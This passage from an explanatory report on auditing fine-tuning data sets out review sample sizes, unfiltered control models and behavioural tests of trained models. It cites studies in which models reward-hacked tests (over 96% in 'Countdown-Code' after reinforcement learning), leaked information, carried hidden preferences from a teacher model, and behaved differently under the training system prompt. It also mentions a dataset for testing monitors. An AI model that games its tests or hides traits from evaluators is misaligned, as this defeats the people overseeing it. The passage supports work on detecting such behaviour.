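If reviewers find nothing wrong in a random sample of $m$ examples, they can be about 95% confident that less than $3/m$ of the data is bad. A clean sample of 300 puts the limit at 1%, which is close to the level that caused trouble in *Countdown-Code*. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes a clean sample of about 3,000, so a report that a sample was clean means little without the sample size.

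It also helps to keep checked and unchecked examples apart, as METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) does. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported results from its tests of monitors only for the fully reviewed part of the dataset.

Searching for suspicious examples, as Azarbal did, finds more problems per hour of reading than reading a random sample, but it can't replace the random sample because it gives no estimate of what it missed. Neither approach will find a trait that exists only in the statistics of the whole dataset.

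#### An unfiltered control

A control model trained on unfiltered examples, like the one in Lambert's code, can reveal whether the filter prevented bad behaviour as well as whether it improved accuracy. In Dixit's experiment, the model trained on the cleaned records had a worrying leaking rate of 24.6%. Without a control, nobody could have told whether the rate would have been even higher without the filter. The model trained on the unfiltered records showed that it would not, although with 1,000 test runs for each model, the experiment could have missed an improvement of up to about four percentage points.

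A further control separates the filter's effect from the writer's. As this control, Dixit used records that were harmless from the start, and Dubiński and colleagues used number lists from teachers that had not been made to cheat. If the laboratory also keeps the same mix of prompts in every set, it can rule out that the filter worked mainly by changing which questions the model saw.

#### Tests of the trained model

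Only tests of the model itself can show how it behaves, and a poorly chosen test can miss a problem. In Dixit's study, scores on general safety benchmarks worsened by similar amounts in all the fine-tuned models, even though some leaked three times as often as others. Feng and colleagues found that direct questions can also miss a hidden preference. Many of their student models replied "Qwen" when asked to name a favourite animal in one word, but brought up the teacher's animal in stories and other everyday answers.

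A trait may appear only with the system prompt used in training, as Nief and colleagues observed, so a laboratory should test with that prompt, with the prompts its users will have, and with none. It should also repeat the tests after any later reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, a test straight after SFT would have found almost no hacking in two models that later hacked more than 96% of the time.
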